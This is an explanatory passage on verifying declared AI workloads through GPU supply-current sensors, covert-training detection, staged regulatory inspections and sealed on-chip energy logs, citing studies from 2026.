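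A sensor outside the chip avoids the operator's software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used an external coil to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU. A model trained on the patterns of idle time and inference then flagged anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing training, including training disguised in five ways.

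The method depends on good recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of honest idle time. That mistake is easy to notice, but a corrupted recording is more dangerous because an operator who secretly included some training in the "inference" sample could presumably cause the model to accept it. Nobody has shown that the method works across a large cluster. Still, an independent sensor has an advantage over the chip's own readings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that Nvidia gives no accuracy figure for the total-energy counter in the A100's generation of chips.

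Regulators don't have to put sensors on every machine. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence should first ask for clarification, then investigate, and only then demand more intrusive checks on a limited part of the site. Suppose an operator reports that 5,000 GPUs were idle all month, but the electricity bill seems too high for that. The regulator could install current sensors only on those racks, which would limit both the cost and how much confidential information inspectors see.

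A sensor installed in June can't show what happened in March. On-chip meters could avoid this problem if they recorded continuously, kept the results sealed inside the chip and released them only in a dispute. Shavit's design allows a chip to store its fingerprints until an inspection. Governments could therefore require the meters before agreeing on when to release the records, as long as the meters recorded from the first day.
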